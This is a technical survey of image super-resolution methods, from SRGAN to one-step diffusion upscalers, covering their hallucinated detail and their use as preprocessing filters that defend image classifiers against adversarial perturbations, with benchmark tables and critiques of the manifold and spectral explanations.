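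Ledig and colleagues first trained the generator as an ordinary regression network, SRResNet, for a million updates, to give the adversarial stage a reasonable starting point. They then trained it adversarially to produce SRGAN, alternating single updates of the discriminator and the generator for another 200,000 rounds on crops from 350,000 ImageNet photographs. Twenty-six people rated enlarged pictures from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). On BSD100, a set of 100 photographs, SRResNet had a PSNR of 27.58 dB and an average rating of 2.29. SRGAN had a lower PSNR, 25.16 dB, but a higher rating, 3.56. The originals received 4.46. Bicubic interpolation had a higher PSNR than SRGAN, 25.94 dB, but was rated only 1.47.

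Wang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *ESRGAN*, kept this scheme and changed most of its parts. Their discriminator judges whether a real image looks more realistic than the average generated one, instead of judging each image alone:

R(real, generated) = σ(C(real) − average of C(generated))

C is the discriminator's raw score, and σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. The generator now receives gradients from real images as well as generated ones. Wang and colleagues also compare VGG features before the activation function sets many of them to zero. For a test picture of a baboon, only about 11% of the features in a deep layer remained active after that function, which left little to compare. They also add a pixel loss to the generator's total loss, with a weight of 0.01.

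ESRGAN also offers a way to choose a point between accuracy and realism without training again. Wang and colleagues start the adversarial network from the regression network, so the weights of the two correspond and can be blended one by one:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_regression + a · θ_adversarial

Setting a to 0 gives the regression network, and setting it to 1 gives the adversarial network. Blending the two networks' output images pixel by pixel is simpler, but they found it left the picture either too blurry or too noisy.

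ESRGAN learned from photographs shrunk by bicubic interpolation, and so has the weakness on camera pictures that regression networks have. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Real-ESRGAN*, kept its generator and made the training damage more realistic. A picture from the internet has often been through several rounds of damage, first in the camera and later in editing programs and on social media. Real-ESRGAN therefore puts each sharp training image through this sequence twice:

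1. Blur it with a randomly chosen kernel.
2. Resize it, up or down, by a randomly chosen formula.
3. Add noise, either the same kind everywhere or the kind that grows with brightness, as in a camera sensor.
4. Compress it as a JPEG at a quality between 30 and 95.

The program draws new settings for each image and skips the second blur in a fifth of cases. Around the last compression, it usually applies a filter that sharply cuts off high frequencies, to imitate the ghost lines that oversharpening leaves beside edges. Networks trained without this filter made those lines stronger. Training on images that had been through only one round of damage produced networks that left noise on walls and blur in a wheat field.

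More varied damage makes the discriminator's task harder, so the Real-ESRGAN discriminator rates every pixel separately, which shows where a texture looks wrong. NIQE measures how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, and lower is better. On photographs from a Canon camera, Real-ESRGAN scored 4.59, bicubic interpolation 6.13 and ESRGAN 6.77, so ESRGAN did worse than interpolation without a network. On ImageNet pictures, ESRGAN did better than Real-ESRGAN, with 3.65 against 4.86. Real-ESRGAN still twists lines in some pictures of buildings and can amplify types of damage it was not trained on.

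### Diffusion, step by step

A diffusion network learns to remove noise, and generates an image by removing it repeatedly from a picture that starts as nothing else. SR3, by Saharia, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement*, applies this to super-resolution. For training, a program mixes a sharp image H with random noise n:

Hₜ = √γₜ · H + √(1 − γₜ) · n

The number γₜ sets the mixture of image and noise. At γₜ = 0.64, the image keeps 80% of its contrast and the noise has 60% of its full strength. The network f receives the noisy image, the value of γₜ and the small image, enlarged to the target size by bicubic interpolation. This enlarged image, L↑, enters as extra channels beside the noisy one. The network predicts the noise n, and its loss is the difference between its prediction and the actual noise.

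To enlarge a new picture, SR3 starts from pure noise and repeats one step, counting t down to 1:

Hₜ₋₁ = (1/√aₜ) · [Hₜ − (1 − aₜ)/√(1 − γₜ) · f(L↑, Hₜ, γₜ)] + √(1 − aₜ) · z

Each aₜ is slightly below 1, and γₜ is the product a₁ · a₂ · … · aₜ. The bracket subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and the factor in front restores the contrast. The term z is a small amount of fresh noise, added at every step except the last. Saharia and colleagues trained with 2,000 noise levels and used at most 100 steps to produce an image.

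Although the network learns by regression, the result is sharp because small steps gradually favour one patch over the other, as the two-pixel example shows. Early on, at γ = 0.1, the second noisy pixel may be 0.5 brighter than the first. That is weak evidence for (0, 1), so the best guess at the original is (0.46, 0.54), which is still almost grey. The step moves only a little way towards this guess, but it makes (0, 1) slightly more likely in the next round. By γ = 0.8, the difference may be 0.9, which makes the best guess (0.02, 0.98). The choice between the two patches comes from the random noise, so another run could end at (1, 0).

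Saharia and colleagues compared SR3 with a regression network of the same architecture, enlarging ImageNet pictures from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256 pixels. The regression network had the better PSNR (27.9 dB against 26.4), but SR3 had the better FID (5.2 against 15.2). FID measures the distance between the feature statistics of the outputs and those of real photographs, so lower is better. In another test, people saw a face enlarged from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128 pixels next to the real one and picked the better version of the small image. They chose SR3's faces almost half the time, and those from two earlier adversarial methods at most 34% of the time.

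*Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement* also reports that the classifier ResNet-50 mislabelled 31.7% of images enlarged by SR3 and 38.3% of those enlarged by the regression network, compared with a baseline error of 25.2%. Realistic texture can therefore help a classifier even when it lowers PSNR, at least on unattacked images. However, the most realistic upscaler is not necessarily the best one for a classifier. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that distortion, distance from natural images and classification error cannot all be minimized at once.

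### From a thousand steps to one

SR3 begins with pure noise although the small image already shows most of the scene. Yue, Wang and Loy (2023), in *ResShift*, begin with the small image plus noise instead. If L↑ is the small image brought to full size, the stages between original and starting point are

Hₜ = H + ηₜ · (L↑ − H) + κ√ηₜ · n

As ηₜ rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the sharp image turns into a noisy version of the small one, and κ controls the amount of noise. The network learns to predict H from any stage of this process, then reverses the process in 15 steps instead of hundreds. ResShift also works on a compressed version of the image, a quarter as wide and high, which a separate network converts back into pixels.

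The number of steps also controls the trade-off. On ImageNet images, ResShift had a PSNR of 25.20 dB and an LPIPS of 0.252 with 10 steps. With 50 steps, PSNR fell to 24.22 dB and LPIPS improved to 0.221.

Other methods add detail using a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of captioned pictures. Selikhanovych, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One-Step Residual Shifting Diffusion for Image Super-Resolution via Distillation*, explain that such a model needs two additions: small trainable layers or a side network to feed it the small image, and a text prompt to describe what it should draw. Some methods use the same prompt for every image. Others, including SeeSR and SUPIR, first use a second model to describe the small image, so a wrong description can lead to wrong detail. According to *MFSR* (2026), these methods typically need 20 to 50 steps, and a common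 technique for strengthening the guidance runs the network twice per step.

One-step versions avoid most of this computation, but training them simply to minimise squared error would produce grey again, because the network would average over the possible images. SinSR, a one-step version of ResShift, first removes the randomness from ResShift's steps so that each starting noise leads to one output. The new network can then learn these pairs without averaging over alternatives. Selikhanovych and colleagues still found its results rather blurred. Their method, RSD, trains a third network on the one-step outputs as if they were real photographs. If that network makes the same predictions as the original ResShift, the outputs must have the statistics of real photographs, so training adjusts the one-step network to reduce the difference between the two sets of predictions.

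The methods below were compared at an upscaling factor of 4. Quality was measured on RealSR, a set of camera photographs with real low-resolution counterparts, and time is how long each method takes to produce one 256 × 256 output on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. MUSIQ is a learned quality score computed from the output alone, and higher is better.

| Method | Built on a text-to-image model | Steps | Time (s) | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | MUSIQ |
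|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPIR | yes | 50 | 17.70 | 24.38 | 0.331 | 63.7 |
| OSEDiff | yes | 1 | 0.075 | 25.25 | 0.299 | 67.6 |
| PiSA-SR | yes | 1 | 0.089 | 25.59 | 0.271 | 68.0 |
| TSD-SR | yes | 1 | 0.074 | 24.88 | 0.281 | 69.9 |
| ResShift | no | 15 | 0.643 | 26.49 | 0.360 | 59.9 |
| SinSR | no | 1 | 0.060 | 25.83 | 0.365 | 61.6 |
| CTMSR | no | 1 | 0.059 | 26.18 | 0.294 | 64.8 |
| RSD | no | 1 | 0.059 | 25.91 | 0.273 | 65.9 |

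SUPIR takes about 200 times as long as PiSA-SR and does worse on all three measures. The methods built on text-to-image models score higher on MUSIQ and lower on PSNR than most of the others, as expected from the trade-off. Comparing RSD with the other methods on LPIPS requires some caution, because RSD includes LPIPS in its training loss. When trained without its additional losses, RSD has an LPIPS of 0.355 on these pictures, about the same as ResShift.

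Papers from 2026 report similar speedups on consumer hardware. *Joint Geometric and Trajectory Consistency Learning for One-Step Real-World Super-Resolution* (2026) reports that its method produces a 512 × 512 image in 0.08 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 11.21 seconds for the older multi-step StableSR. *Bridging Restoration and Generation in One-step Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026) reports 0.26 seconds for its one-step method and 7.9 seconds for SeeSR on an RTX 2080 Ti, a much older card. Larger base models are also coming into use. StrSR, the method of *Spectral and Trajectory Regularization for Diffusion Transformer Super-Resolution* (2026), compresses the image generators FLUX.2 (4 billion weights) and Z-Image (6 billion) into one-step upscalers. Its images look good, but according to the paper, its PSNR and SSIM scores still leave room for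 improvement.

### When the detail is wrong

Both answers in the two-pixel example shrink back to exactly the pixel that the network received. Shrinking an enlarged image and comparing it with the input can therefore reveal gross errors, but it cannot confirm the detail. Saharia and colleagues ran this check on faces. The squared errors, in units of 10⁻⁵, were 2.68 for SR3, 2.71 for the regression network and 161 for PULSE, an adversarial method that sometimes changed a person's apparent gender. Despite its low error, SR3 produced very smooth skin and left out moles, pimples and piercings that the real faces had.

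Comparing several runs of a diffusion network is not a safe test of its accuracy either. SR3 produced nearly the same image every time from the same input, though many different faces would have matched it. Saharia and colleagues advised against any real-world use of SR3 until biases like this were understood and reduced.

Errors are more serious in text than in skin or grass, because a small change of shape can turn a letter into another letter or into a shape that is not a letter. *TGSR* (2026) describes a test with PASD, an upscaler built on a text-to-image model. Of 271,226 pieces of text in the enlarged images, the paper's annotation procedure labelled 76.7% as hallucinated, meaning that PASD had not restored them correctly. The share rose to 86% when the images were damaged in a way that PASD had not been trained on. These figures come from heavily damaged inputs, so they are weak evidence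 about text that is still legible in the small image.

A wrong character on an upscaled number plate can have serious consequences, and there is no surrounding sentence to expose the mistake. On a small, blurred plate, an 8 and a B can look almost identical. A regression network tends to draw something between the two, which a reader can see is uncertain. A generative network draws a crisp 8 or B. If it got each of seven characters right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole plate right only 21% of the time, and the wrong plates would look as clear as the right ones.

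PetaPixel's *Trump Photo Shows the Perils of AI Upscaling Tools* (2025) describes a photograph of Donald Trump that circulated in September 2025 after a user of the social network X enlarged a compressed picture with an AI tool. The tool added strange marks to the president's face and distorted the flag and the letters "USA" on his hat. PetaPixel estimated that the picture may have misled millions of people before X attached a warning. The garbled hat gave viewers a reason to doubt the picture, though the face alone might not have.

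Researchers have only recently begun to measure such errors directly. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts detail as hallucinated if it could not plausibly belong to the small image, or if it differs from the original in a way that people recognise as anomalous. A neat but wrong digit might escape the second test, although the paper also asks raters to mark changes to the meaning of a scene. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that understands both images and text to answer questions about the enlarged picture and the original, to check whether the original supports what the enlarged one shows. Its scores agree closely with human judgements. Both approaches need the sharp original for a full check, so they can help compare upscalers but can't confirm that an enlarged photograph is accurate when nobody has the original.

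### Which kind to use

A regression network is the better choice when someone will measure, compare or identify things in the enlarged image. Its blur does little harm in such work and often shows where information is missing. Ledig and colleagues themselves considered methods that invent finer detail less suitable for medicine and surveillance. Regression networks can also produce wrong lines, so any finding that depends on detail too fine to appear in the small image needs other evidence.

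A generative network gives a better picture than a regression network for holiday photographs, films and games, where plausible detail is as good as true detail. Real-ESRGAN is a reasonable start for damaged photographs, and one-step diffusion methods now offer more realistic texture in a fraction of a second. If faces look too smooth or brickwork too busy, a network with adjustable strength, such as a blended ESRGAN or PiSA-SR, can bring the result closer to the regression network's output.

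The choice between generative and regression networks is less clear when the enlarged image goes to a classifier. Generative detail worked better on clean images in Saharia and colleagues' test, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a super-resolution diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. But generative networks tend to be more fragile than regression networks when an attacker targets the upscaler itself.

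## Placing a super-resolution network in front of a classifier

Mustafa and colleagues built their filter from wavelet denoising and EDSR, neither of which needs new training. Wavelet denoising flattens small fluctuations in an image, and EDSR, the regression network with wide residual blocks, doubles the image's width and height. The defender downloads EDSR's weights, runs every incoming image through both parts and gives the result to the classifier, whose weights stay unchanged.

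### The procedure

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Take the wavelet transform of each channel.
3. Shrink the wavelet coefficients by soft thresholding.
4. Invert the transform and convert back to red, green and blue.
5. Enlarge the image by a factor of 2 with EDSR, for example from 299 × 299 to 598 × 598 pixels.
6. Classify the enlarged image.

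The first four steps come from an earlier defence by Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*. The wavelet transform replaces pixel values with sums and differences. For two neighbouring pixels a and b, the simplest wavelet gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Along both rows and columns, this produces a half-size copy of the picture and three sets of differences, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Repeating it on the half-size copy gives coarser detail. The transform alone removes nothing, because the original pixels can be recovered exactly from these numbers. The removal happens in step 3, which shrinks every difference c:

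c′ = sign(c) · max(0, |c| − T),  T = σ² / σₓ

Here σ is the assumed noise level, and σₓ is the spread the differences in a set would have without noise. The program estimates σₓ from the image by subtracting σ² from the measured variance and taking the square root. Mustafa and colleagues set σ to 0.04, as Prakash and colleagues had done. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 10 of the usual 255 levels.

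Suppose an attack has moved two pixels from 100 to 108 and 92. Their difference, divided by √2, is 11.3. In a smooth picture, σₓ might be 5 levels, so T is 10²/5 = 20. The difference then becomes 0 and both pixels return to 100. In a highly textured picture, σₓ might be 40 and T only 2.5, which leaves the pixels at about 106 and 94. The rule shrinks differences whether they come from an attack or from real detail, so in the smooth picture an edge between 60 and 140 would soften to 74 and 126. An attack that raises both pixels by 8 leaves their difference at 0, so only the coarser levels can remove it.

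Classifiers such as Inception-v3 accept the larger image because they average their last features over all positions, which gives the same number of features for any image size. However, doubling the width and height roughly quadruples the classifier's computation.

The published code, *super resolution adversarial defense* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019), denoises and enlarges images in separate scripts, and the enlargement script takes JPG files. Saving the denoised image as a JPG compresses it again, so a version that keeps the image in memory may give slightly different results.

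### Results against attackers who did not know of the filter

In the main experiment, Mustafa and colleagues tested three classifiers, each on its own selection of 5,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified with 100% accuracy before any attack. They computed every attack on the undefended classifier, so the results hold only for attacks that don't take the defence into account.

For Inception-v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.8%, and the filter raised it to 96.0%. FGSM with a budget of 10/255 reduced accuracy to 30.5%, and the filter raised it to 79.7%. Assuming that images classified correctly after the attack were still classified correctly with the filter, it repaired 96% of the Carlini–Wagner failures but only 71% of the FGSM failures. The Carlini–Wagner attack did more damage but was easier to undo, likely in part because its perturbations are usually much smaller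 than those of FGSM.

Mustafa and colleagues also tested the filter on NIPS-DEV, a set of images from a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks, without first removing the ones that the classifier got wrong. The filter lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.9% to 90.9%. Since it could also correct mistakes, this net loss of 5 percentage points means that it made the classifier mislabel at least 5.2% of the images it had previously labelled correctly.

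This loss matters because most systems receive mainly unattacked images. If the filter lowers accuracy by 5 points on clean images and raises it by 49 points on attacked ones, as in the FGSM test, it improves overall accuracy only when more than about 9% of all images carry such an attack. This threshold is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different sets of images. A defender may also care far more about one deliberate error than about several accidental ones.

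### What each step adds

On attacked images, the wavelet step alone restored accuracy to 76.3%, and super-resolution alone restored it to 95.6%. Most of the recovery therefore comes from super-resolution, and adding the wavelet step can raise accuracy by at most another 4.4 points.

The effectiveness of the wavelet step alone depends strongly on the attack. In tests by Prakash and colleagues on ResNet-50, wavelet denoising gave 95.4% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner but only 40.6% under FGSM and 31.2% under its iterated version. JPEG compression gave 85.5%, 49.1% and 49.1% against the same attacks. On clean images, wavelet denoising kept 98.7% accuracy and JPEG 96.1%. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) similarly found that JPEG did better in most settings, while soft thresholding worked well in specific cases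 and reduced accuracy on clean images less.

Prakash and colleagues tested their defence with soft thresholding and with hard thresholding, which sets small coefficients to zero and leaves large ones unchanged. Clean accuracy was 98.9% for soft thresholding with the formula above, but only 39.5% for hard thresholding. This is weaker evidence for soft thresholding than it appears, because a badly chosen threshold probably explains most of the drop. At the same threshold, hard thresholding changes an image less than soft thresholding does, since it doesn't alter the large coefficients. How the threshold is set clearly matters, as soft thresholding with two other formulas gave clean accuracies of 96.1% and 92.1%.

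Mustafa and colleagues chose EDSR after comparing it with SRResNet and SRGAN, the version of SRResNet trained with an adversarial loss. Later experiments with much smaller networks suggest that the choice of regression network matters little for a defence.

The scale factor matters far more. On 500 clean images, accuracy was 97.2% with a factor of 2, 79.0% with a factor of 3 and 59.2% with a factor of 4. Accuracy probably falls because the classifier learned to recognise objects at a certain size in pixels. A dog's head 100 pixels across becomes 400 pixels across after enlargement by 4, so filters that used to cover an eye now cover part of an eyelid. To use a larger factor, one can shrink the enlarged image back to its original size before classification, as several later variants do.

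### JPEG, random resizing and pixel deflection

Mustafa and colleagues compared their filter with other defences that leave the classifier unchanged. JPEG compression discards fine detail by rounding its coefficients coarsely. Random resizing slightly changes the image's size and pads the border, with new random choices each time. Pixel deflection, the main idea of Prakash and colleagues, replaces 100 randomly chosen pixels with others from their neighbourhood, preferably away from the main object, and then applies the wavelet step. Mustafa and colleagues describe their results as superior across all popular attacks, but pixel deflection did better in at least one case, reaching 66.8% against 64.9% for super-resolution on ResNet-50 under FGSM with a budget of 10/255.

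Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *EITGAN*, repeated the comparison with far less favourable results for super-resolution. They trained their classifiers on five ImageNet classes and set clean accuracy to 80%. They also included total variance minimisation, a defence from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) that rebuilds the image with as little variation between neighbouring pixels as possible. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Inception-v3. The budget was 2 levels for FGSM and 8 for PGD, and neither attack took the filters into account.

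| Filter | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| JPEG | 79.2 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| Random resizing and padding | 78.0 | 63.8 | 57.3 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Total variance minimisation | 75.8 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 72.5 |
| Pixel deflection | 66.3 | 44.9 | 46.9 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| Wavelet step and super-resolution | 78.4 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 |

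Here the super-resolution filter did no better than JPEG compression, which takes a fraction of the computation. Random resizing beat both under FGSM and PGD. On ResNet-50, super-resolution did somewhat better than JPEG under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, but trailed random resizing by 9 to 18 points under all three.

The two comparisons disagree partly because the classifiers in the newer test were much easier to fool. FGSM with 2 levels left Inception-v3 at 4.6% accuracy, while 10 levels had left it at 30.5% in the 2019 experiment. The rival defences may also have been poorly tuned. Pixel deflection lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 2 points in its inventors' own test, but by 16 points in the test by Zhao and colleagues. Both comparisons come from researchers promoting their own defence, so neither settles the ranking. Anyone considering a super-resolution filter should at least test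 JPEG compression and random resizing on the same classifier first.

### A version small enough for an embedded chip

EDSR needs about 3,400 billion multiplications to enlarge one image from 299 × 299 to 598 × 598 pixels. Each multiplication is followed by an addition, so a chip that performs half a trillion operations per second would take at least 13 seconds. *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge* (Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues, 2021), a study from the chip designer Arm, tested whether a tiny network could do the same job.

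The super-resolution network SESR is large during training and small afterwards. Each block uses one convolution to expand 16 channels to many more and another to reduce them back to 16, with no activation function in between. Two consecutive linear operations are equivalent to one, so after training the two sets of weights can be multiplied together and stored as one small convolution. The smallest version, SESR-M2, has 10,608 weights. For 2× upscaling on DIV2K, its PSNR is 33.26 dB, compared with 35.03 dB for EDSR.

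Bhardwaj and colleagues applied JPEG compression before the wavelet step and the enlargement. As in the 2019 study, they selected 5,000 ImageNet photographs per classifier so that clean accuracy started at 100%, and computed the attacks on the classifier alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent under PGD with a budget of 8/255. FSRCNN is an older, small network.

| Upscaler | Weights | Multiplications (billion) | MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
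|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 6.0 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| EDSR | 42 million | 3,400 | 32.5 | 46.4 | 69.6 |
| EDSR-base | 1.19 million | 106 | 33.4 | 48.7 | 69.6 |
| FSRCNN | 24,336 | 5.82 | 35.0 | 49.8 | 69.9 |
| SESR-M2 | 10,608 | 0.95 | 34.7 | 49.7 | 69.5 |

SESR-M2 matches or beats EDSR on all three classifiers with about 3,600 times fewer multiplications, so better image restoration doesn't make a better filter. On Inception-v3, even nearest-neighbour enlargement reached 69.2% after the same JPEG and wavelet steps.

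JPEG compression accounts for part of the success of the small network, SESR-M2. Without JPEG, ResNet-50 reached 46.7% with EDSR and 44.9% with SESR-M2. Adding JPEG raised the SESR-M2 result by almost 5 points but barely changed the EDSR result. The gain from JPEG was less consistent than Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest in their text.

They attribute the low accuracy of MobileNet-V2 to its compact design. Image size may also contribute. MobileNet-V2 normally receives 224 × 224 pixel images, so a 598 × 598 input is 2.7 times as wide as usual, and in the 2019 experiments accuracy fell quickly beyond a factor of 2.

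The absolute accuracies may be unreliable because the attacks seem weak. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size and should be stronger than ordinary PGD, left the undefended MobileNet-V2 at 30.8% accuracy, while PGD left it at 6.0%. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, PGD with the same budget reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 0.1%, compared with 17.1% in these tests. The comparison between upscalers is more reliable, since all of them processed the same attacked images. The tables cover only attacked images, so it remains unknown how much the small networks lower accuracy on clean images.

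Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated speed using Arm's performance estimator for the Ethos-U55, an accelerator for microcontrollers. SESR-M2 takes 20 milliseconds to enlarge an image and MobileNet-V2 takes 46 to classify the result, which allows about 15 images per second. With FSRCNN, enlargement alone takes 144 milliseconds, which lowers the rate to about 5 images per second. The classifier accounts for much of the remaining time, since it needs 0.3 billion multiplications at 224 × 224 pixels but 2.1 billion at 598 × 598.

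Bhardwaj and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that attackers don't know the super-resolution network, because a third party may have installed it on the device. This assumption is weaker if the defender uses a network with public weights, because an attacker could guess which network it is and download it.

### Pairing super-resolution with other steps

Later variants mostly change what happens before the enlargement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial example defense based on image reconstruction*, first reduce the number of possible pixel values, then repair the image with a network modelled on EDSR. With four evenly spaced values (0, 85, 170 and 255), a pixel of 100 rounds to 85, and still does after an attack moves it by 13 levels in either direction. Only pixels near the midpoint between two of these values can change, but those that do jump by 85 levels. Unlike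 the 2019 filter, this method needs training. Zhang and colleagues trained it on FGSM images paired with their clean originals.

The defence works best on simple pictures. The handwritten digits in MNIST need only two pixel values, and ResNet-50 stayed at 98% or 99% accuracy on them under all four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 79%. It raised accuracy under the iterated gradient-sign attack from 23% to 59%, but under FGSM only from 64% to 68%. The budget for these two attacks was 0.005, little more than one level out of 255, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show how well the defence works at the budgets of 8 or 10 levels common in ImageNet tests.

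Zhao and colleagues' EITGAN shrinks the image to half its width and height, then restores it to full size with an EDSR-like network. It also adds a second, learned perturbation intended to cancel the attacker's. Training rewards it mainly for images that the protected classifier labels correctly, so a defender has to train it for that classifier. With Inception-v3, it reached 82.9% on clean images and 97.5% under FGSM.

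Higher accuracy under attack than without one is a warning sign. Zhao and colleagues think the two perturbations together highlight the parts of the picture that matter for the correct label. It seems more likely that the network learned to infer the label from the attack's perturbation. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the pattern contains information about that label, which a network trained on thousands of such patterns can use. This would also explain how EITGAN corrected many images that the classifier had got wrong before the attack. Under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, whose perturbations are much smaller, accuracy was only about 84%.

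Adversarial patches pose a different problem because they change a small area of the image strongly instead of changing the whole image slightly. Khalili, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *SuperPure* that ordinary super-resolution often leaves a patch partly intact and sometimes sharpens it. Their method shrinks the image by a factor of 4, enlarges it again with an adversarially trained network and compares the result with the input. It masks pixels that differ by more than a threshold, because a network trained on natural images should reproduce a patch less faithfully than the rest of the image. It repeats these steps until few new pixels need masking, then enlarges the image and shrinks it back, which weakens whatever remains of the patch. Khalili and colleagues report 58% accuracy against patches spread over many small areas, compared with 0% for PatchCleanser, a well-known defence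 that masks parts of the image.

Some recent designs replace the wavelet step or the upscaler. *Trans-defense* (2025) combines wavelet coefficients and ordinary image features in a trained denoiser, but also retrains the classifier. Park and colleagues enlarge the image, shrink it back and pass it to a diffusion model. Dai and colleagues smooth each colour channel with an anti-aliasing filter, then restore the detail with a super-resolution diffusion model. Their basic version needs no new training of the classifier or the diffusion model.

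Attack programs usually compute perturbations as fractions, while image files store whole numbers. Dai and colleagues found that simply converting AutoAttack's images back to ordinary pixel values restored accuracy to 38.25%, and the anti-aliasing filter raised it to 55.85%. If a test skips this conversion for the undefended classifier, the filter's measured benefit can include repairs that saving the file would have made anyway. A fair test rounds the attacked images to whole pixel values before measuring accuracy with and without the filter.

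## Why enlarging disrupts some perturbations and not others

Mustafa and colleagues argue that their super-resolution filter works because it returns an attacked image to the kind of natural images a classifier was trained on, and because it adds fine detail that breaks up the attacker's pattern. But their measurements with plain interpolation suggest that much of the effect comes simply from the change of scale.

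### The manifold explanation

A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels is a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions, one for each pixel value, and most points in that space look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural photographs lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold, and an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off it. A super-resolution network has only learned to produce natural-looking images, so it might move the image back towards the manifold.

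To test this, Mustafa and colleagues trained Inception-v3 to classify images as clean or attacked, using 10,000 pairs of images. It separated the two groups with 99.6% accuracy, but labelled about 91% of attacked images as clean after they had gone through super-resolution.

This is weak evidence for a return to the manifold. The detector was trained to tell untouched photographs from attacked ones, but its training included no images that had been attacked and then enlarged. It may have labelled these clean only because enlargement disturbed the traces it relied on. The paper doesn't report running the detector on attacked images enlarged by plain interpolation, which would have shown whether enlarging with a network trained on natural images made any difference.

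An attacked image can also fool the classifier while a detector labels it clean. Mustafa and colleagues cite an earlier detector of the same type, by Gong and colleagues, as evidence that attacked and clean images differ. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt that detector for handwritten digits, and it recognised ordinary attacks with 98% accuracy. When they attacked the classifier and detector together, the attack fooled both every time, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

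Something similar may have happened by accident in the 2019 experiment. The full filter restored the correct label for about 83% of images on Inception-v3, averaged over all nine attack settings. If the detector's test images had the same mix of attacks, the detector labelled at least 8% of them clean even though they were still misclassified. The paper does not give the mix, so this is only a rough estimate.

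Even if upscaling did return an image to the manifold, that might not restore the correct label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirms that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but it also constructs others that stay on it. One of these might be a handwritten digit with a slightly unusual slant that a classifier misreads. A filter that moves every image to the nearest natural-looking one would leave such a digit unchanged, because it already looks natural.

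*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) tested a similar explanation for purifiers built on diffusion models. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 8/255, one purifier raised the average ℓ2 distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64 and lowered SSIM from 0.965 to 0.796. As a group, the purified images moved statistically closer to clean ones, as measured by FID, but purifiers with a better FID were not consistently more robust. The distances don't carry over to EDSR, which alters an image much less than diffusion does, but the experiment shows that a purifier can help a classifier without recovering the original image.

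### The spectral explanation

Mustafa and colleagues describe perturbations as generally high-frequency. They compared the frequencies in a clean picture of a bird, its attacked version and the enlarged result. The enlarged picture contained more high-frequency content than the clean one and a sparse remainder of the perturbation. They conclude that this added content is the main reason super-resolution works as a defence.

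One picture isn't enough to establish that, and this one was an odd choice. It had been attacked at a perturbation budget of 16 levels with MDI²-FGSM, which combines random resizing with momentum. On Inception-v3, the full filter restored only 31.7% of images under this attack, fewer than under any other attack in the comparison.

Later studies disagree about how much of a perturbation's effect comes from high frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a classifier's output. These were high frequencies for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies for those trained on ImageNet. Similarly, removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. Mustafa and colleagues ran their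 main experiments on ImageNet, where the spectral explanation has less support.

Maiya and colleagues also criticise the common inference that perturbations must be high-frequency. Many drew it because blurring and JPEG compression, which remove high frequencies, undo some attacks. Researchers can't run the reverse test of removing low frequencies, because that also removes most of what identifies the object.

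The effect also depends on the classifier's design. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed all frequencies above a limit from attacked images, then raised the limit step by step. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks first rose to around 40%, as the objects became recognisable, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation returned. Vision transformers, which compare patches of an image by attention, began to fail at lower frequencies. Removing high frequencies would therefore protect them less, and even convolutional networks misclassified most attacked images at the best limit.

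Two studies suggest that the budget explains part of the disagreement. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested models that process images and text at a fixed budget of 8/255, and reports success rates of 79% for low-frequency attacks and 82% for high-frequency attacks. Fine patterns are more effective when the budget is small, but coarse ones also work when it is larger.

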